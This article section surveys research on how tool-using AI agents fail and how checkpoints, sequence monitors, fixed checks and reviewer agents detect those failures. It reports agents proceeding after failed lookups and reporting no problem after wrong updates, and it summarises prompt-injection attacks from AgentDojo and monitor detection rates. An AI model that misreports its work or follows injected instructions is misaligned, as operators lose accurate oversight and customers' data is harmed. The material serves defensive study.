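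Models with similar success rates can fail in different ways. Li and colleagues gave each failed run one main type. On average, 80 percent of failures involved tool use, for example when an agent carried on after an unsuccessful lookup as if it had worked. In 10 percent, the main failure was a wrong update, meaning that the agent's change to the database went through but was incorrect. The agent sometimes reported no problem. Wrong updates made up 2.0 percent of Claude Opus 5's failures and 8.3 percent of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 succeeded almost as often as Claude Opus 5, in 65.4 percent of runs, but it made wrong updates in about 2.9 percent of all runs, compared with 0.7 percent for Claude Opus 5. In the customer database, that difference would matter far more than one percentage point of success. The true rates of wrong updates may be higher, because a run with both kinds of error is counted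 under only one type.

### Faults that look like data

The prominence of tool failures seems to contradict the finding by Rabanser and colleagues that most models cope with tool faults. The kind of fault probably explains the difference. An agent can often get past a timeout by retrying, but retrying doesn't help if the customer number is wrong.

Fault-injection experiments support this explanation. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' responses. The researchers tested five agent configurations with twelve types of fault and scored each configuration out of 10 on each type. Agents averaged 9.2 both when a tool failed to run properly and on security faults, but only 4.8 when the tool returned bad data. Total scores ranged from 77 to 105 out of 120. Some of the models tested, including GPT-4.1 mini, are no longer the strongest,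 so current agents may do better.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects wrong content, delays and badly formatted responses at the same point, and concludes that larger models are not more tolerant of faults. Its mix of faults comes from public reports on GitHub, where people are more likely to report some problems than others, so the paper offers the test as a stress test and not as a basis for certification. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) instead injects faults into the messages that agents send each other.

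Given these results, a tool that returns an old address without an error message deserves a worse FMEA rating than one that crashes.

### Checking actions before they take effect

Pan and colleagues recommend that every tool call, credential request, data change and outgoing message pass through a checkpoint that the agent can't disable or alter. The checkpoint compares each proposed action with fixed rules, much like the decision module in a Simplex architecture.

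*Agents as Software* (2026) gives an example in which a shop's agent proposes to refund an order. The rule allows a refund only after the returned goods have arrived. An earlier tool call showed that the customer has not sent them back, so the checkpoint blocks the refund. This check does not require interpreting the conversation, and the rule holds however the customer persuaded the model. *StateMirror* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that write software. Before a command runs, a program checks whether the files and software packages it refers to exist.

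General rules catch many attacks but not all. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that places an attacker's instructions in the material an agent reads. Of 1,931 successful attacks, the rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4 percent, only at that call in 17.7 percent, and never in 29.9 percent. A monitor that checks each call before it runs could therefore stop 70 percent of these attacks, while one that reads calls from the log after they have run could stop only 52 percent. Both figures assume that a blocked agent would not have found another way to carry out the attack, which a replay can't show.

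The paper recommends using such general rules to choose which runs a person should review, not to block actions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites evidence that formal monitors of recorded runs raise false alarms on 29.3 percent of harmless runs. Blocking an action at every alarm would stop much of an agent's legitimate work.

### Monitoring whole runs

A checkpoint that looks at one action at a time cannot recognise a harmful sequence of ordinary steps. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor that learns from healthy runs what the next step usually looks like. It then adds up how far the actual steps depart from its predictions:

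S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

Here z_t measures how unusual step t is, and κ is an allowance for normal variation. The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. With κ at 0.5 and a threshold of 3, a single step with a z of 2 raises S only to 1.5. Seven steps in a row with a z of 1 raise it to 3.5, so the monitor detects a slow drift that no single step would reveal.

Dubey compared this monitor with fixed checks. One check recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the data its tools returned, and the coverage check confirms that the agent made every call the task required. He also tested a second language model as a judge, on a different selection of runs:

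| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence monitor | 54% | 17% (11 of 63 healthy runs) |
| Fixed checks without the coverage check | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Fixed checks with the coverage check | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Language-model judge | 55% | 5% |

Dubey wrote the fixed checks after looking at failures in the same runs, which biases the results in their favour. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 93 percent of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. By the rule of three, this supports a false-alarm rate below about 5 percent. The checks perform well partly because a program can recalculate the tasks' answers. No such check exists for whether an agent was right to refuse a customer's request.

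The judge and the sequence monitor had different weaknesses. The judge detected all 21 runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18 percent of the runs with corrupted data. The sequence monitor detected all the corrupted-data runs in the same set. A monitor cannot detect a plausible but wrong number if it has nothing to compare the number with.

Monitors of this kind depend heavily on the agent they learned from. When Dubey moved the sequence monitor to a different model without recalibrating it, it raised false alarms on 75 percent of healthy runs and ranked runs hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.89.

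*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* gives another example of how improving a component can weaken its monitor. One of the monitor's rules was to stop an agent after its second tool error. Once the researchers showed the agents which inputs each tool expected, they mostly stopped making badly formed calls, and the monitor did worse than random selection at identifying wrong answers.

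A monitor set to avoid false alarms can miss most failures. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a monitor that reacts when a coding agent keeps repeating the same steps. At its strictest threshold, it raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3 percent of failures, and on some other kinds of task it triggered too often.

### From logging to isolation

An agent usually has more time than a car. A company can hold a database change for an hour while somebody looks at it, and most customers would not notice. Pan and colleagues recommend responses that become stronger with the risk. For the customer database, they might look like this:

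| What the agent does | Response |
|---|---|
| Changes the customer's own address | Log the old value, so that staff can restore it |
| Changes many records in a short time | Pause the agent |
| Adds a large credit | Ask a person to confirm |
| Tries to delete records | Block the action |
| Keeps looking for a way round the block | Isolate the agent from the database |

Asking a person about every alarm would not work. The fictitious agent fails on about 6 of 1,000 tasks. With the detection and false-alarm rates of Dubey's sequence monitor, staff would receive about 177 alarms per 1,000 tasks, of which 3 would be justified. They would soon approve everything, the weakness that Microsoft's testers exploited. Microsoft therefore recommends reserving the strictest approval for actions that are hard to reverse or affect a lot of people or data. It also advises companies to split combined actions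 into their parts before asking for approval, and to base the request on the actual tool calls instead of the agent's description of them.

Sometimes the system can repair the run itself. Dubey took 55 runs that the fixed checks had flagged, returned each to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and let the agent continue from there. Retrying without further information recovered 16 percent of them. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving it the right answer, recovered 45 percent and raised success over all 120 runs from 52 to 73 percent. Going back to an earlier step works only if nothing irreversible has happened since that step. It did not help when the tool was broken, because the agent fetched the same bad result again.

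### Why a second copy is a weak check

Companies often have one agent review another's work, and the reviewer is often the same model with different instructions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested how independent such a pair is. In an experiment with 18,000 tasks, one agent handed its work to another, and a program checked whether each followed its rules. When both agents were copies of Mistral Small, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks where at least one failed.

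Copies of a language model, like copies of one detector, share their training and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the writer and the reviewer each fail on 10 percent of tasks. If they failed independently, both would fail on 1 percent. With the 90 percent overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both fail on about 9.5 percent, so the reviewer prevents only about one failure in twenty.

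Part of the overlap could come from the handoff, since a mistake by the first agent can mislead the second. But the association became significantly weaker when the researchers replaced the second agent with a different model, which a handoff effect alone would not explain. Choosing the replacement from a different company made no further significant difference. Using different models does not make their errors independent. McDonnell and colleagues (2026), whom Bhardwaj and colleagues cite, combined different kinds of conventional classifier and found that they erred together 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

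Majority voting among agents is less reliable when their failures share a cause. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) analyses a majority vote among three agents. If each agent fails independently on 10 percent of tasks, at least two fail on 2.8 percent of tasks. If half of each agent's failures have a cause that affects all three, at least two fail on about 5.8 percent, and adding more agents cannot bring the vote's failure rate below 5 percent. The component that counts the votes can also fail, and its failure probability sets another lower limit on that rate.

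Shared failures do less harm when agents work in sequence and every step has to succeed. If four steps each succeed 75 percent of the time and fail independently, the whole chain succeeds 32 percent of the time. That rate can rise to 75 percent if the failures coincide, but it drops to zero if they never do, because some step then fails on every task. The four separate rates therefore can't guarantee a success rate above zero for the chain. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range by also measuring how often the agents succeed together and calculating the lowest success rate consistent with all the measurements. For one real chain of four steps, adding more joint measurements raised the guaranteed success rate from 25 to 41 percent.

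### Incidents without exposure

All of these measurements come from tests, but a company would prefer to know how often agents fail in use. Incident reports cannot be used to calculate that rate. In the registry of Kumar and colleagues, a generative AI agent took an action in 336 records, and 81 of those, or 24 percent, involved actual harm. That percentage is a share of the events that somebody noticed, published and linked to an agent, not of all agent actions or failures. Ten reported deletions could come from 10,000 tasks or from 100 million, and the failure rate would be 10,000 times higher in the first case.

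According to Pan and colleagues, engineers could measure an agent's exposure in tool calls or hours of work. Without that measurement, the registry can still help them find causes and check a test plan. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a security benchmark with 1,054 test cases. An attacker triggers every test case, and the cases cover only three of the registry's twelve categories for where an incident arises, so an agent could pass them all and still change the wrong customer's address.
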